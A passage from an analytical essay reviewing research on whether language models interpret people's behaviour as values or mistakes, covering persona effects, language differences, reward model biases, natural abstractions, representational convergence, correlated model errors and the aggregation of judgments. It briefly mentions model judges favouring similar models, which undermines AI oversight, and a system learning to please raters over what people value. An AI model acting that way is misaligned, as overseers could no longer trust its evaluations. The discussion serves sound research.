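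Sun and Wang's re-test is weaker evidence on this one task than it appears, because its prompts told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu and colleagues had found that such an instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so it could have removed the difference the re-test was looking for. GPT and ERNIE, the two families in the original study, still answered differently in the two languages. Sun and Wang's broader finding, that no model showed a consistent tendency across tasks, is stronger evidence against the idea that changing the language switches a model between stable Chinese and American ways of interpreting.

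They also argue that if a simple instruction to play a Chinese person can change the answers, the tendency is not intrinsic to the model. This is a good objection to the claim that GPT has a culture, but not to the many-interpreters argument, which implies that an instruction will bring out a different interpreter.

People's judgments also change with language. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, a study of how models assess mental health cases, cites research in which Chinese-English bilinguals viewed the same case more positively when they read it in English. If a bilingual counsellor judges Dana differently in each language, a model that does the same has learned something true about people, but the user still has to choose which language to use.

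### Whose behaviour it is

*Talent or Luck?* (2025) tests whether models attribute success and failure to effort, ability, luck or the difficulty of the task. These causes are close to the division between values and mistakes, since a student who fails for lack of effort may not have wanted to pass very much, while one who fails through bad luck may have wanted it badly.

Overall, the models credited success to effort or ability and blamed failure on luck or difficulty. But Llama-3.3-70B favoured effort throughout, and the smallest model, Aya-Expanse-8B, favoured difficulty and luck for both outcomes. The models also gave members of marginalised groups less credit for success and more blame for failure. A consistent preference for effort looks like a general outlook that a model brings to interpretation, at least in these scenarios. The differences by identity are harder to defend, since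 few people would endorse an interpreter that explains the same failure differently because of the person's gender.

Some variation may come from missing information, as when the adviser has not heard that Dana turned down a refund. *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (2026) examines how Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma classify social media messages, partly for disaster management. When given the writer's goal and the message's context, the models classified messages better and were less biased in choosing between personal and situational explanations.

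### What models say about their own values

A larger group of studies measures models' own opinions. This is weaker evidence about how models judge others, because a model could rate thrift as very important and still judge correctly that Dana cares more about music. People's own values probably affect how they interpret others, so the results are relevant, but nobody knows how large the effect is.

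According to *Which Humans?* (2023), models' performance on psychological tasks most resembles that of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The more a population differs from those societies, the less the models' performance resembles that of its people (r = −0.70). If the same holds when models judge other people, they will by default more often mistake values for errors in the populations that differ most.

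Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that such results measure anything stable. They gave five models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered, and changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options or requiring a number instead of the option's text. The models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between the countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one prompt style, reversing the options could alone cause a shift that large.

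When told to answer as people of a given country, the models gave answers that were, on average, 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. A prompt that software had optimised on half of the questions reduced this ratio to 1.94, so people from another country still gave closer answers, on average, than the model did. This is a problem for a user who hopes to get a culture's interpretation by naming that culture in the prompt.

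Another of their experiments gave the models 600 pairs of cover letters, in which one letter stressed a value such as individualism and the other its opposite. The ratings changed significantly on three of the six dimensions when the models played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Khan and colleagues treat these roles as trivial variations that should not affect a judgement of quality, but that isn't obvious, since a coach may like a letter that a manager finds boastful. Consistent differences would mean that the roles act as rival interpreters, not that the models are unstable. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

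Earlier researchers had reported that GPT-4o valued the lives of people from some countries above others. Khan and colleagues got a similar ranking when the model had to favour one side, but when they added a neutral option, it chose neutral for every pair of countries. Similarly, if a prompt about Dana allows only "value" or "mistake", the model could give a verdict on a case it would otherwise have called undecided.

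Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, come nearer to testing for a stable outlook. They changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, across 57 attributes, and measured how far each change moved the model's choice between two answers. The measure is a difference in log odds:

d = log[P(A | v₁) / P(B | v₁)] − log[P(A | v₂) / P(B | v₂)]

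where v₁ and v₂ are two values of the attribute. They then tested whether patterns in these effects held for new questions and new prompts. Some did hold for new questions. But when the researchers reworded the prompt, a pattern relearned for the new wording beat the old one in all six models they compared within a single model. Patterns often carried over when only the examples changed. Zhou and colleagues sum this up by saying that persona effects can be "predictable without being portable". If judgements of Dana behave the same way, there is an adviser in the model, but a slightly different one for each way of asking.

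The choice of model may also matter more than the persona. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) simulated social networks of personas run by different models, and rotated which model ran which persona. In networks of four models, the model explained 31.7% of the variation in how many comments a post received, and the persona explained 5.6%. A classifier using the posts' vocabulary correctly identified the model 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time. Attracting comments is very different from judging people, so this supports only a suspicion that a model told to be a musician keeps much of its usual manner.

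### Before and after post-training

The commenter who tried Armstrong's chess prompts on two versions of GPT-3 got sensible answers from the one trained on human feedback and scattered, unhelpful ones from the original. This fits the idea that a base model samples from many interpreters and that post-training settles on one. Another possible explanation is that a base model asked whether Kasparov wants to win may continue with another chess question instead of answering. The scattered replies would be evidence of rival interpreters only if they gave conflicting judgments about Kasparov. The commenter also pointed out that OpenAI could have got different answers by using different groups of people and different instructions for the feedback.

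Models still respond to personas after post-training. Zhou and colleagues compared seven base models with their post-trained versions and found that the average persona effect after post-training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times as large as in the base model. In OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training strengthened persona effects in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, though the effects of gender shrank. An assistant can therefore have a steadier character than its base model when it has no assigned persona, as the persona selection model suggests, and still respond more strongly to personas it is given.

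The practical effect could be large. In the earlier example, two contexts gave Dana a 0.32 and a 0.60 chance of having slipped, a difference of 1.16 in log odds. If training doubled that difference around the same midpoint, the chances would become 0.21 and 0.73, and a reminder would still be the best action in both contexts. If training multiplied it by 4.96, they would become 0.05 and 0.94, and the program would leave her alone in one context and block her purchase in the other. The starting figures are invented, and Zhou and colleagues measured choices and opinions, but a factor of this size is enough to eliminate the safe range.

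Zhou and colleagues also compared the models' personas with real survey groups. The trained version was always more responsive, but it could match people less well. Adjusting the model's confidence removed most of the added mismatch, but not the errors about which groups agreed more than others. A persona may therefore be consistent without resembling the people it represents.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score possible replies during post-training and are meant to represent human preferences. Developers usually make a reward model by further training an existing language model, so it starts from whatever that model has already learned. The researchers had ten leading reward models, built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to 54 prompts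 such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

Reward models built on Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, while those built on Gemma favored words about relationships. The difference was moderate (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), and even the Llama-based models had more relationship words than achievement words among their top ten. In an earlier comparison, a Gemma-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

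The researchers found the same split in the original language models, before any post-training. To compare two models directly, they scored each possible word by

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p and q are the probabilities that the two models give it. Weighting by the average probability keeps words that neither model would ever use from dominating the result. Across all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in the direction of Llama, and the gap tended to widen as the models got larger. The researchers then trained reward models of their own on identical data, and the difference proved durable.

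This is good evidence of a stable difference in outlook, since it holds across prompts, sizes and stages of training. But it concerns which words a model favours, so a Gemma-based judge would not necessarily conclude that Dana bought the ticket for her friends' sake. If the difference extends to judgements of other people, a developer who writes a character for an assistant is starting with a model that already has its own way of interpreting people.

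### An experiment that would settle the matter

The missing experiment would start with perhaps a hundred short accounts of ambiguous behaviour like Dana's. Researchers would ask each model for the probability that the behaviour was a slip, with an option to call the case undecided. They would combine every account with ten personas, five wordings and three languages, and run every combination on five base models and their five post-trained versions. That makes 150,000 prompts before any repeats. For open models, they could read the probabilities directly and avoid sampling noise.

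For one model in one language, the results could be split up as follows, where y is the log odds of a slip for behaviour k, persona i and wording w:

y = μ + behaviourₖ + personaᵢ + wording_w + (persona × behaviour)ᵢₖ + (wording × behaviour)_wk + remainder

If most of the spread in a model's interpretations comes from repeated runs of the same prompt, the spread is mostly noise. Large wording terms mean the model is reacting to details of the prompt. The many-interpreters argument holds only if the persona terms are large and stay the same when the wording changes. The persona × behaviour term matters most, because an adviser persona that calls everything a slip is only stricter than the musician persona, while one that excuses holidays and condemns concert tickets has a different view of what people value.

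Several precautions follow from the studies above. The set of accounts should include clear cases, such as Kasparov playing Deep Blue, on which all personas ought to agree. It should also include versions of each account with an extra fact, such as a refused refund, to which all personas ought to respond. No prompt should fix the persona's nationality in both languages unless that is the point of the comparison. Real advisers and musicians should judge the same accounts, because a model may play an adviser consistently but still produce a caricature. Translation also needs care, because the nearest Chinese word for "regret" may not imply the same admission of error.

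None of these studies ran this experiment. Sun and Wang came closest, with eight models and two languages, but they used a single Chinese persona and asked about character versus situation. Liu and colleagues asked about preferences without allowing for mistakes. Zhou and colleagues have the most suitable method, which tests whether persona effects survive new questions and wordings. It could be applied to judgments about other people with little change.

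With 150,000 answers, almost any difference between personas will be statistically significant, so even a clear result would need a threshold for which differences matter. A better test than significance is whether the difference changes the action. For Dana, a reminder is best at a chance of 0.3 or 0.7, but blocking is best at 0.8.

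## Whether interpretations converge as models improve

Many of the models in these experiments were small or are now old, so their interpretations may conflict because the models were weak. Strong chess programs tend to agree on a move more often than weak ones do, because some moves are better than others. Someone who thinks that human behaviour has a best summary can expect judgements about Dana to converge in the same way. On this view, the adviser and the musician both describe her imperfectly, and a good enough model will settle on the description that best accounts for everything she does.

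### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth's blog post *Alignment By Default* (2020) gives the best-known argument for this expectation. Wentworth imagines a program that simulates every molecule in a group of people. The program would predict everything they do, so it must contain their values somewhere, but nobody could point to where. He concludes that "predictive power alone is not sufficient to define human values", which is close to Armstrong's view. Likewise, a perfect simulation of a forest has no variable that stands for "tree". Yet neural networks trained only to predict develop a simple internal feature that responds to trees, across many designs and datasets.

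Wentworth argues that real networks have to summarise because they cannot track every molecule. Noise wipes out the effects of a cell's exact position inside a tree before they reach anything far away. A natural abstraction summarises the information that does matter at a distance. Learners with limited capacity should arrive at roughly the same one because it lets them predict well with the fewest resources. Wentworth thinks that "human" is such an abstraction and that people's values are one component of it, much as a branching pattern is a component of a tree. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values.

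If he is right, a capable model should have a compact internal representation of what Dana values, and models from different developers should have nearly the same one. That representation should also apply to situations nobody has written about. The adviser's and the musician's verdicts would then be noisy reports of the same thing.

Wentworth later narrowed the claim, saying he was confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions but less sure that values themselves are. "House", "concert" and "regret" could all be natural abstractions even if "Dana values the house more" is not. Another participant in the online debate argued that the boundaries of some concepts, including human values, depend on the mind of whoever uses them as well as on facts about the world. "Mistake" may be another such concept.

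### When two observers must share a concept

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned part of the idea into theorems. They start from Quine's problem: two observers make identical predictions but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Let X₁ be a year of Dana's messages and X₂ a year of her bank statements. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

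redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0

Mediation means that once an observer knows the variable Λ, the messages don't help further in predicting the bank statements. Redundancy means that either source alone is enough to work out Λ. Temperature meets both conditions for two distant parts of a gas at equilibrium, because both parts have the same temperature and nothing else about one helps to predict the other.

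If one observer's latent Λ is natural, any other observer who makes the same predictions, and whose latent satisfies mediation, can compute Λ from their own latent. Mediation means the second observer's latent must capture everything the two sources have in common, and redundancy makes Λ part of what they have in common. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. The second observer could use either the raw messages X₁ or the raw statements X₂ as a latent, so translation is guaranteed only if each of these alone is enough to recover Λ.

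Redundancy is hard to satisfy in Dana's case. Suppose she is equally likely beforehand to be a saver or a concert lover, which is one bit of uncertainty. If her messages alone reveal which with 99% reliability, 0.08 bits remain and redundancy nearly holds, but at 60% reliability, 0.97 bits remain and it fails. Dana seems closer to the second case, because she writes about a house in her messages while her bank statements include an expensive ticket. Natural latents do not always exist, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge, and people often disagree about someone because different parts of the evidence support different conclusions.

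Even a natural latent would not settle whether it represents a value or a mistake. Two latents that are natural over the same observations determine each other, but so do the saver and the sign-reversed Dana who hates saving, since two minus signs convert one into the other. Similarly, the adviser and the musician could represent Dana's response to countdown clocks with the same variable, which the adviser would treat as a weakness and the musician as part of her enjoyment. They could translate each other's accounts perfectly and still disagree about the next ticket.

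A supporter could reply that the model's variables provide a way to separate values from mistakes. A countdown clock pushes people towards mattresses and flights as well as concerts, so a model that predicts many shoppers should represent its effect separately from a love of music. But an influence that affects every kind of purchase isn't necessarily a mistake, because thrift does this too and the adviser would not call thrift a mistake. A rule that correctly classed the clock's effect as a mistake and thrift as a value would be another normative assumption.

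### Similarity inside the models

There is evidence that networks come to represent the world in similar ways. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and inputs that the network treats as alike have representations close together. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared two networks by finding each input's k nearest neighbours in both and recording what fraction of those neighbours the networks shared. If each network lists a photograph's ten nearest neighbours and three appear on both lists, the photograph scores 0.3.

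Among 78 vision models, the ones that could do more tasks had more similar representations. Language models that predicted text better also had representations more similar to those of vision models, measured on Wikipedia images and their captions. Huh and colleagues propose that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They argue that this happens because few representations work for many tasks, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks favour simple solutions.

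The similarity between language and vision models rose to only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. Chance would give k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n inputs, or about 0.01 with ten neighbours and a thousand inputs, so a score of 0.16 can be far above chance even though most neighbours differ.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. Measures that compare the whole arrangement of inputs give higher scores to networks that represent each input with a longer list of numbers. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which favours deep networks. The bound on this inflation grows with √(log M), where M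 is the number of pairs of layers. Going from 12 layers in each network to 48 raises M from 144 to 2,304 and increases the bound by about a quarter.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairing of inputs, as if matching images to the wrong captions, and counting only similarity beyond what shuffled data usually produced. Most of the trend in the global measures then disappeared. Models still matched on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far away those neighbours were.

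Researchers still dispute this result. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction for picking the best pair of layers can itself remove the global trend, so whether representations converge globally "remains open". *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that global and neighbour measures differ in what they compare, as well as in scale. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the representations are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the apparent alignment may be spurious correlation.

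Two models could agree on which stories resemble Dana's and still disagree about whether she made a mistake. Both could place her story next to that of a man who spent his bonus on a cup final and a woman who flew to Lisbon for a weekend, but one could class all three as mistakes and the other as money well spent. The preference for simple solutions doesn't settle the question either, since rival ways of dividing behaviour into values and mistakes can be about equally simple.

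The evidence for convergence is stronger for colours. Networks that learn about colours only from text arrange them much as people see them, and Huh and colleagues got a similar arrangement from images. No comparable second source of evidence separates values from mistakes. Huh and colleagues doubt that their argument covers abstract ideas such as free speech, because these are hard to convey in a picture. They also expect larger models to reproduce the biases in their training data more accurately, not to remove them. A model that did this with interpretations would learn how often advisers and musicians disagree.

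### Whether models' preferences grow alike

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied what models prefer. They chose 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models to choose between pairs of them. They assumed that a model's utility for outcome x varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x), which gives

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

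where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fitting this formula to the choices gives each model a list of 500 means. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had more similar lists. Mazeika and colleagues call this utility convergence and suspect that overlapping training text causes it.

When Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a neutral option, the results undermined one of the preferences that Mazeika and colleagues had reported, the model's ranking of lives by country. This does not test whether models' preferences become more alike. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They collected over 1.2 million choices from five models and varied the task around each choice, so that a model might have to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes held across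 tasks, but trade-offs, such as how many lives in one region equal one in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

The five models also ranked countries on six traits, in each of five contexts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model, changed its choices significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between pairs of contexts. Llama 8B, the smallest, did so in 15. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but if models settle on one set of preferences as they improve, they should become less sensitive to context. Context also moved all five models' rankings in the same direction, towards poorer countries when they wrote a video script and towards richer ones when they answered the bare question.

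In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models ranked types of question similarly, with a median correlation of about 0.79 between pairs. For occupational tasks the correlation was 0.5 to 0.6, and models tended to resemble others of similar strength. The models differed more when they had free time and software tools. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

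The results above concern what models prefer for themselves, but Wang and colleagues also had the models label questions that people might ask. One of the 15 labels was whether the asker would find an honest answer unwelcome. Although the models had similar preferences, they agreed only moderately on the labels. Agreement across all labels was 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and ranged from 0.30 to 0.82 for individual labels.

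In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for things, which is closer to the judgements a program managing Dana's money would need. If a model estimates that Dana would pay $150 for a concert and $100 for a weekend away, it should also estimate that she would want $50 to swap the concert for the weekend. Ford and colleagues concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' judgements. A model that has no consistent account of a person cannot share one with other models. This may improve, since Wang and colleagues found fewer circular preferences in more capable models.

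Similar stated preferences may also be weak evidence of how models behave. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that a single fitted ranking predicted 94% of each model's held-out choices on average, but they found no reliable sign that models try harder for outcomes they rank highly.

### Two kinds of convergence

Even perfect agreement between models would not be enough for the reply. Let f_A(b, c) be the probability that model A calls behaviour b a slip in context c, and let f_B be the same for model B. Models may agree with each other:

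f_A(b, c) = f_B(b, c) for every b and c

Or a model may settle on one division of behaviour into values and mistakes:

f_A(b, c) = f_A(b, c′) for every b and any two contexts c and c′

Suppose both models know everything about how people judge one another, including how the musician, the counsellor and the adviser would each judge Dana. Suppose also that they draw the same conclusions from each context about who is likely to be speaking. Both will then answer 0.32 in the first context of the earlier example and 0.60 in the second. The ambiguity is as large as before, even though the models agree exactly about the facts.

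Training encourages models to learn the different interpretations of different kinds of author. Suppose advisers and musicians each write half of the texts about purchases like Dana's, and that advisers call 80% of the purchases slips while musicians call 10% slips. A weak model that can't tell the two groups apart does best by giving "slip" a probability of 45%, and its average training loss is 0.99 bits per verdict. A stronger model that recognises the kind of author from the style predicts 80% or 10%, which lowers its loss to 0.60 bits. The weak model has one interpretation of these purchases only because it can't distinguish the two kinds of author, and a model that learns to distinguish them ends up with two.

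Wentworth saw a related risk in training on people's feedback. A system that learns from ratings might use its model of what people value, or it might learn how the raters behave, which predicts the ratings better. He hoped the data could be noisy enough to hide the difference, but admitted that the right level of noise may not exist. Better models are more likely to learn the difference. A model trained on raters' verdicts about Dana would then learn what raters say about her rather than what she values.

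Better prediction rules out some interpretations. If Cartwright had been right that a disease made enslaved people run away, people with the disease should have kept running away after they were free. The explanation that they wanted freedom would help a model predict their lives better than the diagnosis would. A defender of the diagnosis could say that the disease acts only in captivity, but the diagnosis would then predict the same behaviour as a wish to be free. Better prediction could not settle which is right, so rejecting the diagnosis would require the judgement that wanting freedom is not an illness.

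Better models may also know more about Dana, and this is the most promising version of the reply. A fact such as a refused refund would settle some disputes, but others would remain even with complete information, such as the disagreement over the Allais paradox or the one between Dennett's two observers of Ella.

### Other reasons why models might agree

Models may agree simply because they learned from the same text, as Mazeika and colleagues suspect. But the overlap is incomplete. Christian and colleagues found that models built on Gemma and Llama kept different leanings after identical further training. Developers also post-train their models in similar ways. Wang and colleagues cite Jiang and colleagues, who argue that training on human feedback rewards consensus and penalises variety, but had no base models to test this. Some developers also train on text that other models wrote, and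 the web contains a growing amount of it.

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) can be used to check whether models are converging on something people share. It compares 18 models with 2,523 sets of highlights that readers made for their own reasons on 120 web documents. Agreement was 0.040 between two readers, 0.056 between two models from 2024, and 0.178 between two models from 2026. Models also came to agree more with readers, but only about as much as readers agree with one another.

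That ceiling would be higher if the models had found a view that readers share. Suppose that each reader's highlights combine a common view with a lot of individual noise, and that the scores behave like correlations. The common view would then correlate with each reader at √0.04 = 0.2, so a model that had found it should agree with readers about five times as well as they agree with one another. Much of what the newest models have in common here probably comes from something other than a view readers share. Highlighting a passage and judging a person both require a sense of what matters, though they are different tasks.

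The rival explanations make different predictions about contested cases like Dana's.

| Why models agree | Base models | Models trained on unrelated text | Newer models of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One interpretation is the best summary | agree | agree | agree more if they predict better |
| Their training text overlaps | agree | disagree | agree about as much as older ones |
| Developers post-train them alike | agree less | may agree after post-training | agree more if methods have become more alike |
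| They train on one another's output | agree if recent | disagree | agree more |

The highlighting study found that agreement rose most strongly with recency. This fits the last two explanations better than the second, but it also fits the first, since newer models generally predict better. Such results therefore cannot distinguish between them.

Models trained on separate text would provide a better test. Researchers could train one base model on English writing from before 1900 and another on Chinese writing from the same period, which would also exclude machine-written text. They would then give both models cases on which the two groups of authors tend to disagree, presenting each case in several contexts. If the models agreed on these cases across contexts, they could not both be copying their authors' verdicts, and this would strongly support the view that interpretations converge. Agreement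 on clear cases, such as whether someone who trips on a step meant to fall, would be very weak evidence. If each model repeated the majority view of its own authors on the disputed cases, and did so more accurately as it grew, then improvement would be making the models better at reproducing the disagreement.

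## Whether pooling many interpretations yields one answer

Models that reproduce people's disagreements about Dana might still be useful if someone counted their verdicts. A developer could ask several models about her case, using many personas and wordings, and act on the majority answer. The outcome would then not depend on whether the adviser or the musician happened to reply.

The best argument for pooling interpretations is that people often agree when they judge one another's rationality, which Armstrong and Mindermann explained by shared normative assumptions. If people do share them, each verdict mixes those assumptions with the interpreter's own quirks. For example, an adviser may have seen too many clients in debt, and a musician may have played to too many half-empty halls. Pooling enough verdicts should cancel the quirks and leave the shared assumptions.

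### When a majority does better than its members

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, concerns a group that votes on a yes-or-no question with a right answer. If every member has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and one member's success is independent of another's, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. For example, if each interpreter is right about people like Dana 60% of the time, a majority vote among 21 of them is right about 83% of the time, and a vote among 101 about 98%.

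As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, these assumptions rarely hold at the same time. Voters who have never met can still err together because the same evidence misled them. We can restore independence by looking only at cases with the same shared evidence, but sometimes that evidence is misleading, and then each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. In a more realistic theorem that allows for such cases, larger groups still do better, but their reliability levels off at roughly the share of cases in which the common evidence points the right way. Suppose that descriptions of purchases like Dana's omit the countdown clock one time in five, and that most voters misjudge those cases. A majority vote among a million voters would still get a fifth of the cases wrong.

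The theorem also requires a right answer that exists before anyone votes. Anyone who thinks there is no fact about whether Dana slipped cannot use the theorem to show that the majority is probably correct. The encyclopedia allows for a weaker kind of fact that a society has constructed, provided it did so before the vote. "Slip" could mean whatever most people in Dana's society would call a slip. This gives the developer something to estimate and is a short normative assumption of the kind Armstrong had in mind. But it also makes the majority right by definition, including about Cartwright's runaway slaves if the society is white Mississippi in 1851.

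### Voters who make the same mistakes

Shared errors reduce the value of extra votes by an amount that can be calculated. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let σ² be the variance of one vote and ρ the average correlation between two votes. Among n voters, the share of right votes has the variance

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

For m independent voters the variance is σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voters:

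m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Twenty interpreters with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 20/10.5, or about 1.9. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand-member committee with a correlation of only 0.1, which counts as about ten. The effective number measures how steady the vote share is, so it is only a rough guide to how often the majority is right.

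Models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Among 349 models from a separate leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. When both models were wrong, more accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even if they came from different developers and had different designs.

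Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 people's résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, a task closer to judging Dana than an exam is. They measured how far each model's ratings differed from human ratings, which they used as the standard even though such ratings are subjective. For a typical pair of models from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. At that level, any number of models would count as at most about 1.5 independent voters.

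Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two good models will agree often just by being right. Their score is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. By this measure too, mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark the answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. The preference was weaker but still present after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A developer who asked one more model to pick the best-argued reading of Dana would probably get the reading closest to that model's own.

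These correlations limit what voting achieves. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on three sets of 1,000 questions that 100 people had also answered. Two sets asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the third asked which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. On the first set, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. For people, the figure was between 4.0 and 5.8 across the three sets. A panel of fifteen models did no better in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

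| Panel and task | Majority | Best single model | Majority if votes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | about 94% |
| Nine models, sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | about 92% |
| Nine models, choosing an explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | about 96% |
| Fifteen models, Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% | not estimated |

Weaker voters can also make a majority vote less accurate than its best member. Kohli found that standard methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when they could use the correct answers. In Dana's case, there are no correct answers to use in setting the weights.

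Kohli counted an answer as correct if most of the 100 people gave it. The result is therefore especially relevant to the consensus reply, which relies on a panel of models to predict what most people would say. On the first set, the panel's majority answer was wrong by this standard more than a quarter of the time.

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, studied an even closer task, in which models infer what their teammates know or intend, partly in the cooperative card game Hanabi. The error rate was 32% for GPT-5.4-mini and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. The chance that three observers all misread the same teammate fell less, from 16% to 9%. If their errors had been independent, it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%. For Opus 5.5, a second and third opinion barely reduced the risk of a mistake. People showed a milder version of the same pattern.

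Shared errors can help or harm, depending on how the program combines the votes. Suppose two models each wrongly call a sound purchase a slip 20% of the time. If the program blocks Dana only when both call it a slip, it wrongly blocks her 4% of the time when their errors are independent and 20% when they always err together. If it blocks her when either calls it a slip, the rate is 36% when their errors are independent and 20% when they always err together. A simple majority is often the wrong rule. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses the votes of 28 models on four tasks to choose the threshold, based on the measured correlations and how bad a wrong acceptance is compared with a wrong rejection.

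*LLMs as a Jury* (2026), however, reports that agreement between different models can pick out correct solutions to reasoning problems better than a separate model trained to score the reasoning. This works when the models' errors are weakly correlated, because their wrong answers then tend to differ while their right answers match. In some cases every model still gives the same wrong answer, and no measure of agreement can detect this. The method also suits questions with many possible answers. If the only verdicts on Dana are "slip" and "not a slip", all the models that are wrong will give the same answer.

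All these studies measured errors against an answer key, and none measured how correlated personas are when they judge other people's mistakes. Personas in a single model may well be more alike than separate models are, because much of the behaviour in Roytburg and Ippolito's simulations depended on the model behind the persona.

### Majorities that contradict themselves

Independent, competent interpreters can still produce an incoherent result when they vote. Suppose Dana's purchase of a concert ticket was a mistake only if she values saving more than concerts and the ticket cost her enough to matter. Three interpreters answer as follows.

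| | Does she value saving more? | Did the ticket set her back enough to matter? | Was it a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | yes | yes | yes |
| Counsellor | yes | no | no |
| Musician | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each interpreter is consistent, yet a majority accepts each of the two conditions for a mistake while a majority also denies that Dana made one. A developer who asks the panel only whether she made a mistake will conclude that her choice was sound, while one who asks about the two conditions and infers the answer from them will conclude that she made a mistake. The interpreters' votes are the same in both cases, so whether the program helps Dana buy the next ticket depends on which questions the developer asks.

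List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered rules that accept any consistent sets of individual judgements, treat all voters alike, and decide every proposition in the same way from the votes on it alone. No such rule can guarantee a collective set of judgements that is complete and consistent and includes whatever follows from it.

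A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of these demands. It could appoint one person to settle conflicts, but for Dana's program that means choosing an interpreter. It could also vote on the conditions and let the results determine the conclusion, but List and Pettit point out that there is no independent way to tell which propositions are the premises. The musician might be surer that Dana made no mistake than of anything about her finances, and reason backwards from that conclusion.

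The group could also require a larger majority. With k propositions, a threshold of more than (k − 1)/k of the votes prevents contradictions. With three propositions, each needs more than two thirds of the votes, so all three interpreters must accept it. None has that support, so the panel reaches no verdict. List and Pettit's remaining practical option is for the voters' views to move closer together before they vote.

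The theorem covers yes-or-no judgements, not degrees of confidence. If the program averages probabilities instead, the interpreters in the table give 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which are consistent because only one of the three accepts both conditions. The program could then weigh the payoffs using a probability of 1/3 and send Dana a reminder. Averaging looks better than voting for this purpose, but both methods need a weight for each interpreter.

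### Who gets a vote

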